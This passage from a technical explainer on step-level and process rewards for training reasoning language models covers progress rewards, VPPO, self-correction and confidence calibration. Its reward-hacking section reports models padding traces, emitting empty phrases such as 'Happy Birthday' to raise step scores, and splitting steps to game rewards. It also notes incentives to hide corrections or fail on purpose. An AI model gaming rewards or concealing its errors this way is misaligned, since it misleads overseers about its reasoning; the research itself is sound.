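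The five-point lead over outcome reward is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, the AMC23 competition, where the score was 82.5 against 60.0. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates every method's scores. On the other two models, the combined reward led outcome reward by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

### Rewarding progress instead of truth

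A reward can also ignore whether a step is true and ask whether it helped. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the reward for step t as the change in the chance of success:

progress_t = P(right answer after step t) − P(right answer before step t)

A separate model, called the prover, estimates these chances by trying to finish the problem from each point. Suppose the prover always succeeds after step 2 of our trace, succeeds three times in four after "so 41" in step 3, and always succeeds again after the model points out the overlap in step 4. The mistake in step 3 then scores −0.25, and the correction in step 4 scores +0.25. When the scores are added up over the whole trace, the intermediate chances cancel, leaving the final chance minus the initial one, so B's total is the same as A's.

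The prover has to differ from the model being trained, because ordinary policy-gradient training already credits a step with its effect on the model's own chance of success. Adding the model's own progress therefore gives the same update as outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues show that the prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A prover can be made stronger by letting the model try K times and counting a success if any attempt works, which turns a chance p into 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a false step cuts the model's own chance from 0.2 to 0.1. The penalty is 0.10 with one attempt and 0.25 with four, but only 0.03 with 32, even though the statement is equally false each time, because a prover with 32 attempts nearly always recovers. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments with search, which picks among candidate steps while solving a problem, four attempts worked best.

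One reinforcement learning experiment added scores from a model trained to predict progress to the outcome reward. Two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, became more than 7 points more accurate than with outcome reward alone, and needed about a sixth as much training to match its accuracy. A small prover worked best for both, although the models it was helping to train soon surpassed it.

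Singh and colleagues examined how much computation such rewards require. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited every segment with the change in the estimated chance of success. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained on outcomes alone. But the continuations used 91% of the tokens generated. When both methods used the same number of tokens, outcome training completed 584 updates, compared with 50 for segment rewards, and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it led by 7.8 points. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four reduced its lead to 6.8 points with equal tokens and 2.2 points with equal time.

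The two results are compatible. The scorer in the earlier work predicts progress without sampling continuations during reinforcement learning, although someone has to generate its training data first. The later work used continuations to estimate the model's own progress, which in theory only makes the outcome reward signal less noisy. Together, the results suggest that a progress reward can help if it adds information from another model and takes little compute.

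### Penalizing failures after the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, take a different approach and leave successful rollouts alone. Their method, VPPO, works like this:

1. The model numbers its steps, so that a program can separate them.
2. If the final answer is right, every token in the rollout gets a value of 1, including the tokens of any false step.
3. If the answer is wrong, a process reward model scores the steps in order. The first one to score below 0.8 counts as the first error.
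4. The steps before the error get a value of 0.5. The error and everything after it get 0.
5. Training subtracts the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. For the most capable model they tested, it also raises any negative advantage on the correct opening steps to zero.

In our group, A and B both count as fully correct, each of C's first two steps gets half credit, and D gets nothing. If the steps are equally long, the mean reward is 0.58. Every step in A and B then has an advantage of +0.42, including B's "so 41". In C, the two true steps have −0.08, compared with −0.50 under outcome reward, and "so 41" has −0.58. So VPPO rewards the same false sentence when the model later corrects it and penalizes it when the model doesn't.

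The method makes sense only if failed rollouts contain correct reasoning worth keeping. In a random sample of 3,000 failures, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the trace on average. A process reward model supplied these labels. On about 300 failures also labeled by OpenAI's o1, the two models' labels for the first error matched 60% of the time. The process reward model placed the error earlier than o1 in 25% of cases and later in 9%, so the true share of usable text may be higher than 34%.

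The researchers also tested whether these openings were useful. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, the model failed all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The opposite happened on one problem. This comparison favors the openings because each one got 32 continuations and a problem could have up to 32 openings, which allows up to 1,024 attempts, compared with 32 from scratch.

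The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The "average" row uses a version of the average rule from the four-rollout example, which puts 80% of the weight on the step scores.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| Outcome only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Average step score and outcome | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

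VPPO beat outcome reward by 1.4 to 1.9 points, while the average rule scored 1.4 to 3.1 points below outcome reward. VPPO's gains are modest, and about two-thirds of the gain on the 8-billion-parameter model comes from one competition. VPPO also raised the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 128 attempts by 2.5 to 6.6 points. Another method used the position of the first error but spread the resulting reward over the whole trace, and it beat outcome reward on only one of the three models. Using a small scorer for VPPO adds only about 10% to the time each training step takes.

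Liu and colleagues also prove a result about hard problems, modeling reasoning as a tree with H layers of steps and very few correct paths. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning a near-optimal strategy takes at least 2^H/H samples with outcome reward, but at most H when correct openings are rewarded. For 20 layers, that is about 52,000 samples versus 20. Real traces are messier than this tree, but the result explains why the method can help when every rollout fails and outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

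VPPO shows that locating errors in failed solutions can improve accuracy. But it never checks solutions that end correctly, so its success is no evidence for penalizing a mistake that the model has repaired, such as step 3.

### How models exploit step scores

Training reinforces whatever raises the score most easily, which may not be better reasoning. Under the average rule, C could raise its reward from 0.33 to 0.46 by adding ten true but useless lines such as "100 is an even number". Under the minimum and all-steps rules, padding doesn't help, but every extra claim could lose reward, so a model does better by making fewer claims that a scorer could check.

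Setlur and colleagues saw a version of the useless line in practice. When they rewarded each step for the prover's absolute chance of success instead of the change in it, the model learned to begin its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover is as likely to succeed after the question is restated as before, so the step got a good score without making progress. The progress reward gives such a step roughly zero. In one printed example, the model has to work out x² + y² − z² + 2xy for given values. It writes that it will plug in the values and simplify, then answers −2 instead of −12.

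The collapse that Cheng and colleagues observed with summed scores had a similar cause. In one rollout, three steps of general planning scored well, and several of the six solution steps contained errors. Summing the scores made the planning more likely and the faulty steps less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving anything. In a variant that subtracted an average for each step, longer traces lost more reward, so the model put everything into one very long step.

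Models can also learn to write text that scores well without solving the problem. The minimum method kept training stable for longer, but when step scores were the only reward, the model eventually learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step without information about whether more will follow, and a polite phrase contains no error. In the main run this began at training step 270, when answer accuracy fell sharply while the step scores kept rising. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern with several older scorers, though not with their own. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented these empty or irrelevant replies, because they fail that check.

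VPPO also had a loophole. It originally rewarded everything before the first error, and the model learned to split its working into many tiny steps. If a long step contains a mistake near the end, splitting it moves most of its text into the rewarded part. Liu and colleagues fixed this by no longer rewarding the last part of the text before the error, a stretch as long as the question. They acknowledge that the method still depends on how the model numbers its steps.

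In most of these experiments, nobody knows the true quality of the model's reasoning, only the score and the final answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can compute that quality exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and the program can identify which features of the request determined the decision. The researchers trained the model on several imperfect rewards while tracking the true quality of its explanations.

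One of these rewards checked whether the features the model cited were sufficient to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything. In one late example, it named eight features when three were enough. The reward reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. When the researchers trained on the true score instead, it rose to 0.87. A reward for the decision alone also did badly because the model almost always got the decision right. In 137 of the 150 training steps, the rollouts all earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those steps.

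A step reward can improve the model's reasoning steps when it measures the right thing, even where outcome reward no longer helps the model learn. It causes problems when the scorer gives too much credit for something the model can easily produce. Arunkumar and colleagues found that random scoring errors only made training less effective, while errors that gave too much credit led to padding. The padding did harm in all ten of their repeat runs, but the amount of harm varied, and the task is much narrower than open-ended reasoning.

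### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

DeepSeek ran into these difficulties early in its work on R1. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, citing reward hacking and the extra computation they require. It also says that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. It added that its failure did not show that the approach could never work.

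Steps are now easier to define and check. VPPO has the model number its steps, and current models are far better at finding errors in written proofs than those of early 2025. Most of the learned scorers above are still vulnerable to reward hacking when they are the only source of reward, though the one Zhang and colleagues trained was an exception. Adding a few checks on final answers can help considerably.

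Outcome reward was still the usual starting point for researchers in 2026. Singh and colleagues, writing in November, say the algorithm that applies one outcome-based advantage to the whole solution is widely used, and Arunkumar and colleagues call checking only outcomes the default. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes step scores are valuable and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of an answer check. None of these three papers surveys practice at the companies behind the largest models.

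## Effects on exploration and self-correction

DeepSeek gave up on process rewards for mostly practical reasons. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, raised the more basic objection that even a flawless judge of reasoning steps might be bad for training, because a model learns to search and backtrack by making mistakes and recovering from them.

### The Kimi k1.5 argument

The argument is about the value function, which gives the chance that a model will reach the right answer from each point in its trace. Older training methods such as PPO learn an approximation of this function, called a critic, and use the critic to credit individual steps. A step that lowers the chance of success gets a negative advantage.

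Suppose a model partway through a problem could take a step that leads directly to the right answer or one that contains errors. A perfect critic would give the erroneous step a lower value, and training would penalize it. But the Kimi team calls exploring that step "extremely valuable". If the model takes it, notices the problem and still reaches the right answer, it can learn the pattern of trial and error. In the counting problem, a perfect critic would penalize "so 41" even in a rollout that goes on to find the overlap, whereas an outcome reward would reinforce "so 41" and the correction together.

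The team presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment that tests it. The main benefit it cites for leaving out the critic is more efficient training. Kimi k1.5 did well without one, scoring 77.5 on the 2024 AIME against 74.4 for OpenAI's o1, but that doesn't show that a critic would have made it worse. Before reinforcement learning, the team also trained the model on a small set of long traces that included reflection and checking, so it did not have to discover self-correction by itself.

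### When recovery outweighs the penalty

Outcome reward also penalizes the mistake on average over many rollouts. Suppose that after counting 25 and 16, the model writes "so 41" half the time and subtracts the overlap immediately the other half. If it subtracts immediately, it always gets the correct answer, 33. If it writes "so 41", it notices the overlap and corrects the answer to 33 three times in four. Its chance of success is 0.875 before this step and 0.75 after "so 41", so a perfect critic gives "so 41" an advantage of −0.125.

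Under outcome reward, a rollout that recovers from "so 41" has an advantage of 1 − 0.875 = +0.125, and one that doesn't has −0.875. Three-quarters of them recover, so the average is 0.75 × 0.125 − 0.25 × 0.875, which is again −0.125. More generally, if b is the chance of success before the false step, q the chance after it and c any extra penalty for falsehood, then:

average advantage of the false step = q − b − c

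advantage in a rollout that recovers = 1 − b − c

With no extra penalty, training makes the false step more common only if q is greater than b. This can happen on a hard problem, where a failed attempt may reveal a constraint that the model would otherwise miss. A perfect critic would also reward the step in that case, but an extra penalty for falsehood can make training discourage it even though it helps. With c at 0.25, a rollout that recovers from a false step still reinforces that step until the model succeeds on three-quarters of its attempts.

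Like a progress reward, the critic also rewards the repair, so the model can learn to correct "so 41" after writing it while also learning not to write it.

This doesn't fully answer the Kimi team. The two methods agree only on average, and real training uses small groups of rollouts and often rescales or limits the updates. The team also says its main goal is to teach strategies that work on new problems, not just to raise accuracy on the training problems. A mistake that lowers the chance of success on one problem might still teach a habit that helps on others.

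Work on better critics offers a rough test of whether precise penalties for bad steps hurt learning. If they do, a more accurate critic should make training worse. *TPPO* (2026) describes a trace in which the chance of success, estimated by sampling continuations, fell between two points while a standard critic predicted a slight rise. Training with a critic that tracked such changes better led to higher scores than ordinary PPO, including on scientific coding and Countdown, a number puzzle that requires a lot of trial and error. This counts against the idea that precise penalties hurt learning, at least when learning is measured by task accuracy.

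Another, simpler explanation for why developers did well without critics is that the critics were poor. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures on long traces to biased value estimates and a reward signal that did not reach the earlier steps from the end of the trace. In *SPPO* (2026), the critic could distinguish right traces from wrong ones only near the end, and it failed to penalize the intermediate steps of wrong traces. Critics like these could hardly have discouraged useful mistakes. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) concludes that developers should build stronger critics, and proposes one that reasons in writing before giving an estimate.

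Kimi k1.5's own training also penalized detours. Among correct rollouts, the shortest got a length reward of +0.5 and the longest −0.5, multiplied by a weight. A model that wrote "so 41" and then corrected it would usually score lower than one that went straight to 33. The team found that the length reward could slow learning early on, so it added the reward only later in training.

### Training on mistakes and their repair

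The best evidence that mistakes are useful comes from experiments that put them in the training data. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by calculating 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The researchers trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 problems. They gave one model only a shortest solution to each problem and the other the full record of a simple program's search, including dead ends and backtracking. The program never found the answer in 43% of these searches. The model trained on searches solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the model trained on shortest solutions.

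Gandhi and colleagues then improved the search model with reinforcement learning. One version, which used a critic and a reward for correct, short solutions, gained about 6 points. The improved models made fewer arithmetic errors and visited fewer positions before reaching an answer. They also solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original search programs had failed on. In this case, neither a critic nor a reward for brevity stopped the model from getting better at search.

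However, a step in Countdown can be true and still lead to a dead end. For example, "74 − 44 = 30" is true whether or not it helps to reach 18. A penalty on false steps would apply only to arithmetic errors, which the search model made about twice per trace, and would leave almost all of this exploration unpenalized. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against penalizing false claims, though it is good evidence against training only on polished solutions.

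Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, came closer to step 3 with iGSM, the synthetic word problems that Puduppully and colleagues later used. They inserted mistakes at random points in correct solutions. Each mistake was the start of a calculation that needed information not yet available. After it came a marker for going back, and then the correct solution continued. At the highest setting, each sentence had a 50% chance of following a mistake. The researchers trained every model on the same amount of text, so those trained on mistakes got fewer problems.

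Accuracy rose from 78% to 94% on one set of hard problems that had 23 operations, when training problems had at most 15. The model also made fewer mistakes than one might expect from its training data. When each sentence in that data had a 20% chance of following a mistake, the model went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 50%, it went back two to four times.

One variant separates learning to correct a mistake from learning to make it. The researchers left the mistakes in the text but excluded them from the training objective, so the model learned to continue after a mistake without learning to write one. On the same hard problems it scored 93%, and across all the tests it averaged 97.7%, against 97.5% for the model that had learned to write the mistakes as well. So a model can learn to recover without any reward for the error. (The errors here got no weight, which is milder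 than a penalty, and this was imitation, not reinforcement learning.)

The mistakes didn't have to be realistic or come from the model itself. Ye and colleagues also created artificial mistakes by inserting a later step of the correct solution too early, and in this synthetic setting these worked nearly as well as carefully designed errors. But a model that had seen only error-free solutions did not learn to correct mistakes through light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of parameters. Retraining all the parameters did teach correction, but it took as much training as including the mistakes from the start.

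Later work used errors made by the model itself. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), a small model explores a problem, a program checks its moves, and each failed branch becomes a training example. The model learns to return to the last good point and state why the branch failed. The researchers repeat this as the model improves, so that the examples reflect its current errors. The table compares the share of problems it solves with the share solved by the same model trained only on correct solutions.

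| Task | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks) | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The large gain in the first row comes from a task that is nearly impossible without backtracking, since the model can see only the exits from its current position. In Blocksworld, backtracking helped solve just over 11% of the problems that only this method solved, so most of the improvement there probably has another source, such as the extra training examples.

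To test whether training in rounds mattered, Beresnev and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model once on all the data they had collected. It reached 69% on the mixed Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82% for the model trained in rounds. This suggests that a model learns more from its own current errors than from those of an earlier version, although the order of training also differed. With a different method of choosing which branches to explore, the two approaches did about equally well on the hardest puzzles (54% and 55%). Tripling the number of passes over the failed branches made the model better at choosing where to return to, but usually lowered the number of puzzles it solved.

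A developer can also reward self-correction directly. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model attempts a task, gets feedback, writes a reflection and tries again, and training reinforces successful second attempts. The second attempts earned more reward than the first, and more than the attempts of a model trained on outcomes alone. For writing tasks, *R2-Write* (2026) rewards a revision if the model identified a real problem and the final text fixes it. This improved the quality of revisions and made the model's reasoning about 20% shorter.

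A model rewarded for correcting itself could make errors on purpose so that it can fix them. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) rewards an agent's reflection according to how much further the agent gets afterwards than it did on the branch it abandoned, so a worse first branch would mean a larger reward. But the reward applies only to the text of the reflection, and a separate objective trains the actions, which removes much of the incentive to fail first.

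### Training against wrong steps

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) combines a penalty on wrong steps with training in how to repair them. The first training stage starts from a correct opening and makes the right next step more likely relative to a wrong one. In the second, the trace already contains the wrong step, and the model learns to flag and correct it instead of building on it. The table shows the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

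| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 53.9% |
| Avoiding wrong steps only | 55.3% |
| Repairing wrong steps only | 53.1% |
| Both, in that order | 55.6% |

For this model, practice at correcting errors helped only after training against those errors. An instruction-tuned version showed the same order of results. The differences are small, but they go against the idea that penalizing wrong steps prevents a model from learning to correct them. The study used the same collection of errors for all seven models, and average accuracy rose for each, so errors from other sources were again good enough. It also cites Kumar and colleagues, who found that imitating written corrections works badly because the errors in the data differ from those the model makes. They instead used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

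TP-GRPO, the method in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, uses a penalty that grows as the model gets better at a problem. Its judge searches a successful rollout for the point where the model identifies a mistake, often at a word like "wait". It then traces the mistake to its source and labels the steps in between. Steps that examine the error count as correct. The method merges neighbouring steps with the same label into one "thought", so the model can't earn extra reward by repeating good steps.

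True steps keep the advantage they would have had under outcome reward. A false thought has the penalty subtracted from that advantage. If p is the share of rollouts that succeed, then with the settings in the experiments:

advantage of a true step = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a repaired error = √((1 − p)/p) − p

The experiments used eight rollouts per problem, which gives these values:

| Successful rollouts out of 8 | True steps, including the correction | Repaired error |
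|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +2.52 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 5 | +0.77 | +0.15 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −0.17 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.00 |

If the model solves the counting problem once in eight attempts, training reinforces the error "so 41" almost as strongly as the steps around it. Training starts to discourage the error when about 68% of attempts succeed. Once every attempt succeeds, training still discourages the error but no longer reinforces the correction.

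In failed rollouts, the judge compares the model's reasoning with the written solution that follows it. Steps used in the wrong solution get the usual negative advantage, and ideas the model tried and dropped get 0. If a model began listing all the multiples, gave up and then answered 41, only the reasoning behind 41 would be penalized. This can also penalize sound steps, such as the first two here, but the judge doesn't need to solve the problem to identify which steps led to the answer.

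TP-GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.1 to 50.1 using 700 problems, while outcome reward reached 49.6 with 4,250. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 63.8 to 67.2 with TP-GRPO and to 65.3 with outcome reward. The efficiency comparison omits the compute used to run a 32-billion-parameter judge. TP-GRPO's training data also differed, because the researchers removed solutions without step rewards and skipped correct ones with short reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on traces with more reflection.

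When the researchers kept only the rewards for correct solutions, which include the penalty on repaired errors, the smaller model's score rose from 28.8 to 32.0 on the 2024 AIME but fell from 22.5 to 22.3 on the 2025 AIME. These results are too mixed to show whether penalizing repaired errors helps. The researchers also acknowledge that too much emphasis on process rewards could harm exploration, and that they have not tested the method in long training runs.

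The penalty also gives the model an incentive to hide its corrections, because in a successful rollout the judge looks for mistakes that the model has admitted. If the model replaced "Wait, that counts the 8 multiples of 12 twice" with a silent recalculation, its earlier false claim, "so 41", might escape the penalty. Labelling the reflection as correct protects that sentence from the penalty but doesn't remove the incentive.

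### Which errors lose reward

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DASH, a method meant to reduce overthinking, in which a model keeps reconsidering after it has found the right answer. DASH looks for places where the model commits to an answer, for example by writing "the answer is 33", and compares each one with the correct answer. It adds reward for text that leads from one stated answer to a right one and subtracts reward for text that leads to a wrong one. The exception is the reasoning before the first stated answer, which gets the normal positive credit if the rollout ends correctly, even if that first answer was wrong. So if the correct answer is 33, a model that goes from 41 to 33 is not penalized for the 41, but one that goes from 33 to 41 and back loses reward for the text that led it from 33 to 41.

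Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the Kimi argument disappears once it is clear which errors each method penalizes.

| Training | An error the model later corrects | An error it never corrects, in a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | More likely | Less likely |
| VPPO | More likely | Less likely |
| DASH | More likely before the first stated answer, less likely in a later detour to a wrong one | Less likely after the first stated answer |
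| TP-GRPO | More likely on hard problems, less likely on easy ones | Less likely if it leads to the final answer |
| Avoiding wrong steps (first stage of the two-stage study) | Less likely | Less likely |

The Kimi argument concerns the middle column, while VPPO's gains come entirely from the right-hand column. Liu and colleagues also expect their method to help exploration, because rewarding the sound opening of a failed attempt encourages the model to look for other ways to continue from there. DASH mostly targets revisions that make things worse. Only TP-GRPO and the two-stage study clearly penalize errors like the one in step 3, and both also protect or reward the correction. None of these results supports a rule that makes the whole self-correcting trace less likely.

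### What researchers have measured

If a model makes fewer mistakes, its accuracy can rise even as it gets worse at catching them. To detect this, researchers would need to measure how often the model errs, what share of those errors it corrects, and whether it still finds varied solutions over many attempts, which few have done.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared DASH with a version of DeepSeek's algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With DASH, phrases that abandon an approach, such as "let me try another way", fell by 41%, and expressions of doubt fell by 14%. Phrases that point out a contradiction, such as "can't be right", rose by 13%, while the length of the traces hardly changed. Average accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.5%, and models trained with DASH often recovered more reliably from a wrong intermediate answer. But more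 checking didn't always help. On the 2025 AIME, phrases that point out a contradiction became more common and accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The counts also come from matching phrases, so they may include some that aren't self-correction, such as "which is impossible" in a proof by contradiction.

In the two-stage study, a model trained with the main method flagged 33% of wrong steps, compared with 55% for a model trained more directly on self-correction. However, the main method produced higher accuracy on MATH (51.0% against 48.7%). The first stage may have removed the errors that are easiest to notice, or it may have made the model less likely to check its work. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the methods also differ in other ways.

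The best evidence on success over many attempts is VPPO's gain on AIME problems with 128 attempts. *ExpRL* (2026) found that step-based and outcome-based rewards from a language model judge both improved success over several attempts, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The gains were clearest with a low or moderate number of attempts. *ExpRL*'s rubric for reasoning behaviour counts self-corrections, restarts and returns to an earlier decision, so these behaviours can be measured. But neither result shows the separate effect of penalizing errors that the model later corrects.

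A penalized model may also make too few mistakes to practise correcting them. If it writes "so 41" in 20% of its attempts, about 97% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain the error at least once. If it does so in 1% of attempts, only about 15% will. The model then gets little practice at self-correction on that problem and needs little, but the skill might fade before it meets a harder one. Developers can reduce this risk by training more on problems the model still gets wrong. Kimi k1.5's training, for example, sampled problems in proportion to how often the model failed them.

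## Effects on guesses and stated uncertainty

On a hard problem, the best next step is often to guess. The model writes down a hypothesis that is probably false and tests it, and the result narrows the search either way. A penalty on false claims makes each guess risky, and if the penalty is too large, the model earns more reward by writing only what is almost certain.

### What a guess costs

Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false one loses c points and silence earns 0. If a claim has probability p of being true, writing it earns on average:

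p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

Suppose training gives a model 1 point for each true intermediate claim and deducts c points for each false one. Stating a claim that has probability p of being true raises the model's expected score only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c is 1, 75% when c is 3 and 90% when c is 9. When c is 3, stating a hypothesis that has a 30% chance of being true loses 1.8 points on average, so the model scores better by leaving it out, even if it is the most likely hypothesis.

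A guess can still be worthwhile if it helps the model reach the right answer. If a right answer is worth 10 points, testing the 30% hypothesis has to raise the chance of success by at least 18 percentage points to offset the expected loss of 1.8 points. If a right answer is worth only 1 point, no increase in the chance of success is enough. Asserting three incompatible possibilities loses even more, at least 5 points, because at most one of them can be true.

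Rules without an explicit penalty also have thresholds. When the reward is the average step score, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's probability of being true is higher than the average score of the steps already in the trace. If four of five steps are true, the threshold is 80%. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this result for scorers that average over steps.

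The same arithmetic is a good argument for penalizing wrong final answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else sets c at 0, so a guess always beats "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use this scoring. Outcome reward has the same form, so it also encourages a model to guess when it has no good answer. They propose penalizing errors and stating the threshold in the question, for example by asking for an answer only if the model is more than 75% confident.

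In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, without any stated penalty, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. The change lowers its score on a test of accuracy but greatly improves it on a test that penalizes errors.

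These results don't justify the same threshold for reasoning steps. Someone may act on a wrong final answer, and "I don't know" is a useful alternative. A false hypothesis in a trace does little harm if the model tests it before relying on it. Its value comes from the test, so it can be worth stating even when it is unlikely to be true. The case for a high threshold is stronger when an agent acts on a step before checking it.

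### Scoring claims by their stated confidence

Instead of choosing between a flat claim and silence, the model could attach a probability q to each claim. Let o be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, charges the squared error (q − o)². On average this comes to:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero when q equals p, so the best report is the true probability. The second term remains, so a claim with a 30% chance of being true receives a penalty of 0.21 even when the model reports exactly 30%, while leaving the claim out still carries no penalty.

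Adding a constant bonus for each claim would fix this, but it would also reward padding again. A bonus of 0.21 gives the 30% hypothesis an average score of zero, and 0.25 covers the worst case, a claim that is as likely to be true as false. With a bonus of 0.25, though, "100 is an even number" scores the full 0.25, while the hypothesis averages 0.04. A developer could limit the bonus to questions chosen in advance, such as "how many numbers are divisible by both 4 and 6?", but would then need to know which intermediate questions matter.

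Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this problem for final answers by adding a reward for being right:

R = o − (q − o)²

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the model's stated probability of being right. If the model has a chance p of being right and reports it accurately, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². A 30% guess therefore gets 0.09 on average, more than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, and a more likely answer always gets more. The best strategy is provably to give the answer most likely to be right, with an accurate probability. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, a 30% guess would get about −0.31 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer, which would still get 0, would be the better choice.

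To test the reward, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. One of the paragraphs was missing in a third of the questions, and both were missing in another third. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence as a number. The table compares the trained model with the original and with one rewarded only for correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into ten confidence bands.

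| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward almost eliminated the error in the model's confidence on the training task, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other tasks, the model's confidence was still well off, but much better than after ordinary training. In a separate run on mathematics, the error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and accuracy was almost identical. Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the extra analysis. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the confidence reward had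 an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

This reward grades one number per rollout, the model's confidence in its final answer, and none of the claims in its reasoning. The model can still try a hypothesis it considers 30% likely, as long as its confidence in the final answer is accurate. So a developer who mainly wants to stop models from giving wrong answers confidently can make a lot of progress without penalizing reasoning steps. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a similar change after calibration training, with wrong answers going from high to low confidence.

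Other versions of the reward are easier to exploit. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with one variant of the Brier score learned to give up on hard questions instead of making an educated guess. On one question, it gave up in 6 of 8 attempts. A step reward with the same flaw would probably have a larger effect, because a model can leave out a step more easily than an answer.

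Scoring every claim by its confidence would also require many more numbers and labels. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that when models write their confidence as text, training tends to reduce it to a handful of distinct values. It instead reads confidence from the model's probabilities for a special pair of tokens. *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable* (2026) estimates confidence in each reasoning step from how concentrated the model's predictions are for each token. Both methods avoid cluttering the trace with percentages. But a model can be sure of a claim and still be uncertain about the next token, because there are several ways to phrase the claim.

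### The opposite loophole

The penalty can produce more hedging or less, depending on whether labellers count hedged guesses as claims. If they count only flat assertions, a model can avoid the penalty by hedging everything. The counting problem would become "perhaps 25 multiples of 4, perhaps 16 multiples of 6, so perhaps 41", and the reader could no longer tell the solid steps from the doubtful one. If labellers also count hedged guesses, the model learns to leave them out of its reasoning.

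*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) had to limit excessive hedging when training models to describe images. Its reward compares individual claims in a caption, and a model could game the judge by making its claims vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore allowed each caption some uncertain phrases without penalty, with more allowed in longer captions. Each phrase over the limit multiplied the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases cut it to 61% of its original value.

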